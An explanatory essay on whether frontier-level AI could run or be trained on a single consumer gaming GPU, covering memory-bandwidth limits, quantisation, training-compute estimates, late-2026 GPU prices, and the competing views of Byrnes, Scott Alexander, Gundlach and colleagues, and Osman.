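# Could brain-inspired or more sample-efficient AI run at frontier level on consumer hardware, and how far behind data centres would it be?

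## What it takes to run and to train a model on a home computer

The most capable AI models run in data centres. Companies train them there on many thousands of specialised chips, and nearly everyone uses them over the internet. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a person learns to talk, reason and do a job from a tiny fraction of the text used to train such a model. Researchers have therefore asked whether AI needs so much energy and data, or whether a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given date) could run on consumer hardware, meaning a computer that a person can buy and keep at home, typically with one high-end gaming graphics card, or GPU. Much of AI policy depends on the answer, because a government can find a data centre far more easily than a home PC.

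Some researchers think current training methods are hugely wasteful and that an algorithm closer to the brain's would let human-level AI run on a single gaming graphics card. Others expect no such breakthrough and think ordinary efficiency gains will bring each level of frontier ability to home computers after a delay. A third group argues that data centres could use any better algorithm too, with far more computation, and so would keep their lead.

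In late 2026 the frontier is a handful of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index that combines many tests, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on the same index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The companies keep the contents of these models secret, so nobody could run them at home even with a big enough machine. At home, people run open-weight models, which anyone can download.

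### Running a finished model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with input text. Training sets the parameters, which then stay fixed when the finished model is run, a process called inference. The model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token, the chip works through the parameters again, doing about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a chip does each second.

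A gaming card has FLOP/s to spare for this. What it runs short of is memory. The parameters have to fit on the card, and the card has to read every parameter it uses, once per token. Its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can read from memory each second, therefore puts a ceiling on how fast the text comes out:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

NVIDIA lists its GeForce RTX 5090, the top gaming card of late 2026, with 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second. The card can hold more parameters if each is stored less precisely. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, a common format for training, 16 billion parameters fit in 32 GB. Rounding each to 8 bits raises that to 32 billion, and rounding to 4 bits raises it to 64 billion. This rounding, called quantisation, also reduces the time needed to read each parameter, but it loses some accuracy, usually not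 much at 8 bits and more at 4.

Speed also depends on how many of its parameters a model uses for each token. A dense model uses all of them. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters, which take up 13.5 GB at 4 bits each, so its ceiling is 1,792 ÷ 13.5, or about 133 tokens per second. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a small router inside the model picks a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B stores about 30 billion parameters and activates about 3 billion per token. All 30 billion have to be in memory, because the next token may need different experts, but the card reads only the active 3 billion for each token. At 4 bits these take up 1.5 GB, so the ceiling is nine times that of the dense model.

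| Bits per parameter | Parameters that fit in 32 GB | Dense model, 27 billion | Mixture of experts, 30 billion stored, 3 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 billion | 54 GB, does not fit | 60 GB, does not fit |
| 8 | 32 billion | 27 GB, at most 66 tokens/s | 30 GB, at most about 600 tokens/s |
| 4 | 64 billion | 13.5 GB, at most 133 tokens/s | 15 GB, at most about 1,200 tokens/s |

Real speeds fall below these ceilings, often well below for mixture-of-experts models, because overheads that barely matter at 100 tokens per second start to dominate at 1,000. The card's 32 GB must also hold both the parameters and a working record of the conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), a talk on running models locally, describes local models that support a million tokens of text at once, but the record of that much text may not fit on a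 gaming card alongside the model.

The card's arithmetic units are mostly idle while it generates text. A token from the 27-billion-parameter model takes about 54 billion operations, and the card can do 209.5 trillion per second at 16 bits. That is enough for nearly 3,900 tokens a second, but memory bandwidth limits the card to 133. Data centres use the spare capacity by serving many people at once, so the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to dozens of conversations. A home user can do the same only by running several conversations in parallel, for example with a dozen AI agents, until the conversations fill the memory. Because memory bandwidth can be the limit, FLOP/s is a poor guide to how well a chip runs models. Bogaart and colleagues note that inference performance can improve by much more than FLOP/s suggests.

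The bigger open-weight models don't fit on one card. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active per token. At 4 bits it needs 372 GB, or twelve gaming cards, and Osman describes running it on a server with eight professional cards or on a special workstation. A PC could instead keep the parameters in ordinary memory and send the active ones to the card as needed. But those take up 20 GB per token, and the slot that connects the card to the rest of the computer carries about 64 GB per second, which limits the model to about three tokens a second. That is slower than most people read, and few home PCs have 372 GB of ordinary memory. Companies no longer publish the sizes of their frontier models, but Epoch AI lists the GPT-4 of 2023 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which at 4 bits would fill 28 gaming cards.

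Size is only a loose guide to ability, though. Osman reports that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model beats a slightly older Qwen model with 397 billion. The smaller model's documentation confirms this for some coding tests, but the larger model still scores higher on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. So nobody can tell from a parameter count how much ability will eventually fit into 32 GB, and much of the dispute over home AI is about that question.

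### What the hardware costs in late 2026

The RTX 5090 came out in early 2025 at a list price of $1,999. Epoch AI used it as the standard for home hardware, at "under $2500", in a comparison of models up to August 2025. The best models that fit on it matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. The card now costs far more than that. Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, found that prices of current graphics cards were still rising in August, with no sale discounts. In September an RTX 5090 cost around $5,000 in the US, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). The cheapest one in Germany cost over €5,200, two and a half times the list price there, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). By mid-October the card was no longer available from NVIDIA's own shop and the asking price on Amazon was $8,500, as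 reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*.

The main cause is a shortage of memory chips. Windows Central (2026) attributes the price rise to the cost of the memory on the cards, which led NVIDIA to charge card makers more from July. For a while in August, an HP desktop with an RTX 5090 cost $4,389.99, less than the card alone. Cheaper cards have also gone up. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that prices across the market rose 35% in three months.

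Rumours also circulated in October that NVIDIA was ending production of the 5090 to free manufacturing capacity for AI chips. Tom's Hardware, citing Taiwanese news sites, says an NVIDIA vice-president denied this. It also relays reports that the company has put its planned mid-generation refresh on hold. The next full generation may arrive in 2027, according to a rumour in TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch*. For now, gaming cards offer at most 32 GB of memory, and the price of a card with that much has more than doubled.

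Even without the shortage, home cards improve slowly. The RTX 3090 of 2020 had 24 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 936 GB per second, and could do 71 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A little over four years later, the RTX 5090 had a third more memory, nearly twice the bandwidth and three times the arithmetic speed. It draws 575 watts, up from 350 for the 3090 and close to thirty times what the brain uses. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page specifies a 1,000-watt power supply for the whole computer.

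### Training a model

Training runs the same machinery over an enormous body of text, and after each batch it nudges every parameter so that the model predicts the text a little better. The usual estimate of the computation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Inference also needs two of the six operations. The other four, roughly, are used to work out which way to adjust each parameter.

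By the rule, training a 27-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, a realistic amount for a recent open-weight model, would take 6 × 27 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An RTX 5090 at its full 16-bit speed would do 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. No training run keeps a chip fully busy, and 40% is a fair assumption, which leaves about 2.6 × 10²¹. Training would therefore take about 900 years on this card, although the same card can run the finished model at up to 133 tokens per second.

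In one year the card could train a model of about 5 billion parameters on about 90 billion tokens, but a model that size would not fit in its memory with the standard training method. That method stores each parameter along with its latest adjustment, a more precise copy and two running averages. Together these take about 16 bytes, compared with half a byte for 4-bit inference. The card's 32 GB therefore has room to train about 2 billion parameters this way, or to run 64 billion. Programmers can train larger models by moving data between the card and the PC's main memory, but this slows training.

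The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take one RTX 5090 about 190,000 years. It produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Grok 4 is no longer near the top, and some newer and better models seem to have needed less compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models for the most part used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the later stages of training. One RTX 5090 would need 38,000 years for that. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic was speaking of most of the Claude models it released this year, so the strongest may have used more. Training a frontier model would therefore take one home GPU roughly 100,000 years, a figure between the two estimates that is probably right to within a factor of three or so.

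Advertised speeds can make the gap look smaller. NVIDIA's product page lists the same card at "3352 AI TOPS", or 3,352 trillion operations a second, which is sixteen times the speed used here. That advantage falls to eightfold for models that can't save time by skipping zeros, and the rest comes from calculating with 4-bit numbers. Training at 4 bits works, at least in part: NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model that way, as Osman mentions. If every step of a run could use 4-bit numbers, the 100,000 years would shrink to about 12,000. Data-centre chips also run faster at low precision, so using it shortens training at home without narrowing the gap.

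Pooling cards is hard because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and the 5090 lacks NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection between cards. Data centres are built around such connections. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, NVIDIA's standard data-centre chip of a few years ago. At the same 40% of peak speed, the site could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about three weeks.

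The gap has also been growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grew about a thousandfold in the little over four years that the top gaming card took to triple in speed. If Anthropic's figure is typical, the growth in single runs may have slowed since. The 100,000 figure counts only the run that produced the finished model, not the earlier experiments.

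Someone who wants a frontier model at home can therefore either copy one that a data centre has already trained or train one themselves. The copy only has to fit into 32 GB, and transferring the file takes an evening at most. Training one at home within a year would require a learning method that needs about 100,000 times less computation than today's.

People who hope for such a method usually point to how little data humans need, but sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs to reach a given ability) is different from compute efficiency (how little computation it needs). A method that needs a tenth of the data but has to go over it a hundred times uses ten times as much computation as one that goes over the full data once.

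## The view that a brain-like algorithm would need only one gaming GPU

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, thinks somebody will eventually find an algorithm that needs this little hardware. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, guesses that an AI as capable as a person, thinking at human speed, would need "something like one consumer gaming GPU", and that the same GPU could train it from scratch. Byrnes means this as a warning, because he expects such an AI to be extremely dangerous, and he hopes the people looking for the algorithm fail.

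The idea is older than language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, used to describe a small team building a "brain in a box in a basement" with very little computing power. The AI would then improve itself far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes says most AI safety researchers now consider that scenario wildly unlikely or already refuted. He defends most of it but doesn't think the self-improvement is necessary, because an AI good enough at AI research to improve itself would already be good at everything else. The decisive step would therefore have come before the self-improvement.

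### The cortex as an existence proof

Byrnes's argument begins with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers of neurons. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts with random connections and learns vision, language, movement and reasoning in much the same way. Even if that is wrong, he argues, the description of the brain's algorithm has to fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of data. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had any obvious use on the African savannah.

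Byrnes thinks a compact and very general learning method exists, but nobody knows what it is. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do. If one of them were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into a simulation that does what people do, but the simulations so far have only been toy models.

A small genome limits how long the instructions can be, but not how much computation they take to carry out or how hard they are to discover. A critical comment under *Foom & Doom 1* points out that a 30-page guide could also explain the core of a modern language model, yet developing one still took many years of research. The cortex is good evidence that a better learner than today's AI is possible. Whether it would fit on a gaming card depends on how much computing the brain does, and Byrnes's guess rests on a separate estimate that a single good GPU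 does more operations per second than the brain.

### A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute

Byrnes also estimates that training would take 1,000 times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. His baseline is GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is 5,000 times less than the 10²⁶ FLOP that Anthropic gives as the usual upper limit for its frontier models, and 25,000 times less than the largest known training run.

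An RTX 5090 can do about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP a year, so the run would take one card nearly eight years, or about one year if every step used 4-bit numbers. Byrnes allows in a footnote that training on a single consumer GPU might take "many months", but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need two months at 40% of full speed. The figures agree to within a factor of ten or so, which is reasonable for a guess like this. A small company or a university lab could afford any of these runs.

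Byrnes doesn't extrapolate from the efficiency of language models, because he thinks a different algorithm would follow a different curve. A well-known 2020 comparison provides a small-scale precedent. It found that transformers (the design behind today's language models) and LSTMs, an older type of network, improved at different rates as they got more compute. That result shows that curves can differ, but not that the next algorithm will need thousands of times less compute.

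### From "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get the new method from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He says *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast built around language models, has millions of person-years of research in that gap. Byrnes expects the transition to take at most two calendar years, and wouldn't rule out it happening in a single training run.

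The reason is that the two kinds of AI learn differently. A language model gets most of its ability by imitating human text, which makes it useful early but, Byrnes argues, limits it to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as children do. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created one, whereas a language model trained without any grammatical text would never produce any. For an AI that learns this way, most of the work is in reaching human level. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and going far beyond it took little more. Researchers who got stuck could also consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers, whose details would start to make sense once somebody understood the outline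 of the algorithm.

The critical commenter disputes the AlphaZero comparison, estimating that going from a skilled human Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute. If the same held for general intelligence, and Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP were enough for human level, strong superintelligence would take between 6 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would take 230 to 2,300 years on one RTX 5090, leaving a home user near human level, but only minutes to hours in the largest data centres.

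The same commenter expects inefficient versions of the method to come first, perhaps needing 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, and expects developers to combine them with language models. On that view, somebody with a big cluster would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Byrnes replies that he can't see what would keep the method at that intermediate stage even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. The commenter suggests it would be the difficulty of improving efficiency, which has taken years of work in every kind of AI so far. The commenter's view seems the better default, because Byrnes's view requires the brain's method to arrive nearly complete, which is rare for new methods.

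### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection is that someone would already have found an algorithm this valuable. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier, but he gives some examples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also compares the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which was still unproved in June 2025 despite a $1 million prize. He writes that even billions of dollars might not have been enough to produce a proof, and that the proof might still turn out to be elegant in hindsight.

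Seventeen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

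The analogy's basic point still holds. A solution could have been found at any time in 167 years, and great rewards didn't produce it, so the failure to find a brain-like algorithm is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Nothing yet supports the part about elegance. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A short proof may still turn up. Human experts unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement in October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

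The proof is stronger evidence against another of Byrnes's replies. Some people accept that there is a better paradigm (a whole approach to building AI, such as the language model) but expect AI agents to discover it as they steadily take over AI research. Byrnes predicted that language models would help only in the way that ordinary research tools such as PyTorch, a standard programming library, do, but making a crucial suggestion about the Riemann hypothesis goes beyond the help that PyTorch gives.

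Mathematics is a favourable case because Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but a learning algorithm can also be tested, by running it. If Byrnes is right about compute, each test would need little of it, and a company could set thousands of AI agents to try out candidates. This might fail if he is also right that the correct method looks unimpressive until shortly before it works, because test scores would then do little to help the agents identify promising candidates. Byrnes also answers that he doesn't much care who finds the algorithm, since his concern is what happens afterwards. But who finds it matters a good deal for home computers, because a method discovered by a company's own agents starts out as that company's secret, while one published by an academic is available to everybody at once.

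### Whether language models will get there first

Byrnes's scenario assumes that language models won't reach superintelligence before the new method arrives. In *Foom & Doom 1* he asserts this ("not soon, not ever") and declines to argue for it, though he admits he could be wrong. He says, for example, that they will never start a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He deliberately keeps part of his reasoning private. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) explained that if his ideas about what language models lack are right, publishing them could speed up the AI he fears. Withholding them is consistent with that concern, but it leaves outsiders with little to check.

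If the claim was that language models would stop improving, results from 2026 count against it. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that in August, Claude quickly gave up on the Riemann hypothesis and worked on a related question instead. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the points the hypothesis concerns lie where it predicts they all do, and Claude raised that to 67.2%. The full proof came three months later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests an AI in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal and the rules without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives its score as 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when the model could keep its reasoning between requests.

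Byrnes says he never meant that sort of stall. In a note added to the 2023 post in June 2026, he said he regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that chess engines also get better every year, but they aren't going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things while always being bad at others that matter more.

The best clue to what those other things are is a thought experiment in the discussion under Byrnes (2026), *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Suppose a language model were trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given several textbooks on the subject to read. Byrnes predicts that it could not build on them to answer hard new questions. When a person studies for months, the connections in her brain change, and she gradually comes to understand a sentence about eigenvectors. The model's parameters stay fixed,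 so for every token it writes, it has to interpret the textbooks again in one pass through a limited number of layers. Byrnes doubts that the model could overcome this limit by writing notes to itself, however many it wrote.

A critic in the same discussion replies that notes do get around it. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so a long chain of reasoning can have far more steps than the model has layers, and training could teach the model to write explanations that suit it. The ARC-AGI-3 result somewhat supports the critic, because keeping the earlier reasoning added 37 percentage points. Still, the rules of a small game are much easier to learn than a branch of mathematics. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, which would be a far better test than another benchmark score.

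Byrnes (2026) also argues, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, that today's models get most of their ability from imitation. Developers train them first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. In his made-up example, imitation raises the chance of solving a task from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Measured in bits (the number of times the chance doubles), imitation contributes 322 and reinforcement learning 10. Readers objected that a few bits can matter more than all the rest. Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning makes a huge practical difference, but argues that the models still work mostly with concepts that people supplied.

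He interpreted the AI mathematics of the first half of 2026 in the same way. Mathematicians with the background knowledge could quickly fit a new AI result into concepts they already had. This isn't true of the Riemann proof, which nobody yet understands. It may contain new ideas, or it may combine familiar ones at a length no human would attempt. Until somebody understands it, nobody can use it to settle whether language models invent concepts.

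None of this has changed Byrnes's mind on the main points. In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, two weeks after the Riemann proof, Byrnes (2026) describes the same threat he has worked on since 2019, a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex that is different from language models and more powerful. In a comment under the post on imitation, he still maintained that there is a kind of "figuring things out" that language models can't do, "not now and not ever". But he admitted that he finds it hard to predict from this what future models will or won't do. He is confident that they couldn't invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, and he leans towards thinking they couldn't wipe out humanity either. Because the limit he proposes leaves room for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it is hard to test with anything a model is likely to do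 next year.

The case for an algorithm that needs little compute doesn't depend on this limit, though. Even if language models reached human level in data centres, a method that needs 1,000 times less compute could exist. Byrnes would then be wrong about the order of events, but he might still be right about what a gaming card can do.

### How soon a new paradigm could come

Byrnes guesses that superintelligence will arrive "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025. The low end reflects how fast the field has moved before, since he counts five years from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. He doubts that anyone will get there sooner, given the state of the research, but doesn't rule it out.

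The blogger Scott Alexander reaches similar dates without any theory of the brain. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, addresses people who think that AI needs a new paradigm and therefore that there is no hurry. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form, if *t* years have passed since the last big advance, the chance of waiting at least another *s* years for the next is:

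chance = t ÷ (t + s)

The chance falls to 50% when *s* equals *t*, and to 75% when *s* is a third of *t*. Transformers appeared nine years ago, so another advance as big as transformers has a 50% chance of coming within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the wait is sixteen years for a 50% chance and about five for a 25% chance. He thinks the waits will be shorter than this, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and will grow faster still once AIs can contribute to the research.

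The same formula gives a deep-learning-sized advance a 37% chance of arriving 5 to 25 years from now, a 24% chance of arriving sooner and a 39% chance of arriving later. So Byrnes's window is reasonable, if a little narrow. But the formula is crude, because its result depends on which past advances one counts, and it can't be used to predict whether the next one would need less compute to run.

Alexander expects a new paradigm to start in a data centre rather than on a home computer. He argues that when an old approach ran out, new paradigms let developers keep turning more computation into better results. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, which the companies have now done. He therefore thinks any frontier lab that adopted a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough computation to train models the size of a human brain, and progress would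 continue from where language models had stopped. Byrnes roughly agrees with Alexander about when a new paradigm might come, but thinks tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could train it once they knew how.

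## The view that ordinary progress will bring frontier ability home without a new architecture

Home users may not need a new paradigm. From May 2024 to May 2026, the MacBook Pro's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB, yet the best open-weight model that would run on it rose from 10 points to 47 on the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. That reads too much into the scores, since nobody knows whether 20 points means twice the ability of 10. Still, the improvement was large, and it came without new hardware or a theory of the brain. Osman credits better data, better training recipes, more training after the initial imitation stage, and mixture-of-experts designs.

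If this continues, each level of frontier ability should reach home computers some time after it appears in data centres. The best theoretical argument for the view has a stronger conclusion, that small developers will end up almost level with the largest ones.

### Two developers with the same start

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, imagine two developers who each start in 2017 with $1,000. That buys about 10²⁰ FLOP, which was still enough to train a leading language model at the time. The small developer keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the large one multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Both benefit equally from better chips, which give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each operation 2.8 times as effective each year. Effective compute (raw computation multiplied by the gain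 from algorithmic progress) therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one.

The small and large developers are realistic stand-ins for a home user and a frontier company. By 2027 the small developer's $1,000 buys 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about what an RTX 5090 can do in a year of training. The large developer uses about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of.

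The paper compares the two by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Loss falls as a power of effective compute, *C*:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor. Text is never wholly predictable, so no amount of computation gets a model below it. Each doubling of effective compute removes about 10% of whatever loss remains above the floor. The gap between the developers after *t* years is then:

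gap = A × [(g_alg × g_h)^t × C₀]^(−α) − A × [(g_alg × g_h × g_i)^t × C₀]^(−α)

Here A is 1070, α is 0.155, C₀ is the starting 10²⁰ FLOP, and the three growth rates are 2.8 for algorithms (g_alg), 1.4 for hardware (g_h) and 3.57 for investment (g_i). With those numbers the formula simplifies to:

gap ≈ 0.85 × (0.809^t − 0.664^t)

So the small developer removes 19% of its remaining loss each year and the large developer removes 34%. The gap between them widens for 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero, because by then the large developer has little loss left to remove while the small developer still has plenty.

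| Year | Small developer's loss above the floor | Large developer's loss above the floor | Gap | Years until the small developer matches the large one's model of that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 0.9 |
| 2020 (peak) | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 | 3.1 |
| 2027 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 9.3 |
| 2037 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 18.6 |

At the peak, the large developer's model typically gives the correct next token 22% more probability than the small developer's does. This advantage falls to 9% by 2027 and about 1% by 2037.

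Gundlach and colleagues don't calculate the last column, but it follows from their equations, and it shows the delay growing. By 2027 the large developer is spending about 336,000 times as much as the small one. The small developer's effective compute would take 9.3 years to grow by that factor, so it would match the 2027 frontier only in 2036. Each year that investment keeps growing adds roughly 11 months to the delay. In the same model, then, the small developer falls further behind in time even as it catches up in loss. The delay in years is what determines how long a government would have before a dangerous ability reached private homes, and the paper gives no sign that it will shrink.

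Investment can't grow like this for long. Under the formula, the large developer would have to spend over $110 trillion on its 2037 model, about what the whole world economy produces in a year. When Gundlach and colleagues modelled the growth stopping after five years, the gap in loss hardly changed. The delay does change a good deal. It stops growing once the ratio of the two budgets is fixed, so a halt after five years would hold it at 4.7 years.

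### Whether a small gap in loss is a small gap in ability

Loss doesn't directly measure how useful a model is, so Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that converts it into a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from law to religion. The gap in scores behaves much like the gap in loss, opening and then closing. But no model in their data had scored above 80%, so the curve levels off there, and any two models that keep improving will end up with the same score even if their other abilities differ. The large developer keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row, which matters for AI agents because their work consists of long chains of steps.

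The paper also estimates how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which model is better, with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens is 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which gives 13 when the gap is at its peak and 30 in 2027. The models therefore become harder to tell apart, but "indistinguishable" would be too strong, because even in 2037 the judge would need only about 220 tokens, a longish paragraph. A person without access to the models' probabilities would need far more.

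Evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, with the best one sold for between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The gap was widest in 2023 and 2024 and then narrowed quickly, sooner than their training formula predicts. When they sorted models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed to be holding steady or widening, though they call these data inconclusive. Parameter count is the better guide to what a home computer can run, because memory is the limit there. The formula predicts that the gap for models of 7 billion parameters will peak around 2027, so a gap that was still widening in 2025 would neither refute nor support it.

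The argument assumes that both developers train models to predict the next token in the same fixed distribution of human text. That described the models of 2020 well. Today's developers also use reinforcement learning and text written by other models, which can teach skills that are rare or absent in human writing. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their result carries over. Byrnes's view that imitation still supplies most of a model's ability would support extending it to these models, though the small part that reinforcement learning adds can matter a great deal.

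Even with human text alone, a tiny difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability. A model must learn arithmetic to predict the answers to sums reliably, but so few tokens on the internet are such answers that learning it barely lowers the loss. The paper also makes an exception for contests, in which one side looks for situations that the other handles badly and a slight edge can decide who wins. Some measures of ability have no ceiling, and on those the larger developer could pull ahead indefinitely. The convergence result is best taken as a claim about tasks that people already do and write about, for which it is plausible.

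### From training at home to running a copy

A nine-year delay applies to someone who trains a model from scratch for $1,000, but a home user can download one instead, and the paper's argument for inference is much more optimistic. It assumes that a user has a fixed budget of one cent per million tokens and that the price of running a given model falls ninefold a year, the slowest of the published estimates it considered. The user can then run a model nine times larger each year. Because the optimal training compute rises with the square of a model's size, this corresponds to 81 times the training compute each year, or 227 times once algorithmic progress is included. The frontier's effective compute grows only 14-fold a year, so the user soon catches up and runs the frontier model from then on.

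Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this counts some of the algorithmic progress twice. The bigger problem for home computers is that a lower price per token doesn't make a model fit into 32 GB. Data centres can cut prices by serving more people with each chip, but home computers need the number of parameters required for a given ability to fall.

### Osman's forecast for one gaming card

Osman bases his forecast on that number. In mid-2026 he predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2 in about 18 months, or late 2027, and he called this conservative. He meant that somebody would release a much smaller model that was just as good, not that GLM 5.2's own 744 billion parameters would fit on the card.

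His method is to extend the "densing law", which comes from a study of 51 open-weight models in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. On five standard tests, the number of parameters needed for a given score halved about every three and a half months:

parameters needed after m months = parameters needed today × 2^(−m ÷ 3.5)

At 4 bits each, 64 billion parameters fill the card's memory. The law implies that a model of that size would match GLM 5.2 in 12 months, and that a 27-billion-parameter model, which leaves room for long conversations, would do so in 17 months. Osman's estimate therefore adds little caution to what the law implies.

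On the Intelligence Index, a widely used measure, a model small enough for the card nearly matched the leading open-weight model two months after that model's release. GLM 5.2 came out in June 2026 with a score of 51, the highest of any open-weight model (Artificial Analysis, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026). On 14 August, Alibaba released the smaller model, Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 52, one point behind GLM 5.2's updated score (Willison, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026). An Alibaba model of similar size from February had scored 30 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*).

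It is less certain that the small model equals GLM 5.2. Artificial Analysis has since moved to a harder version of the index, and its *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model only 20 points on it. Harder tests lower every model's score, so the fall doesn't prove that GLM 5.2 is better, but it does show how much the old index left out. On Terminal-Bench, a test of coding and other command-line work, the Qwen model scores 79.8% on version 2.1 and 5.6% on version 4.1. It answers 17.3% of a set of difficult factual questions correctly. It takes 28 minutes per task, while the median for comparable models is 16. A home user may have to wait longer, and rounding the model to 4 bits could slightly reduce its accuracy.

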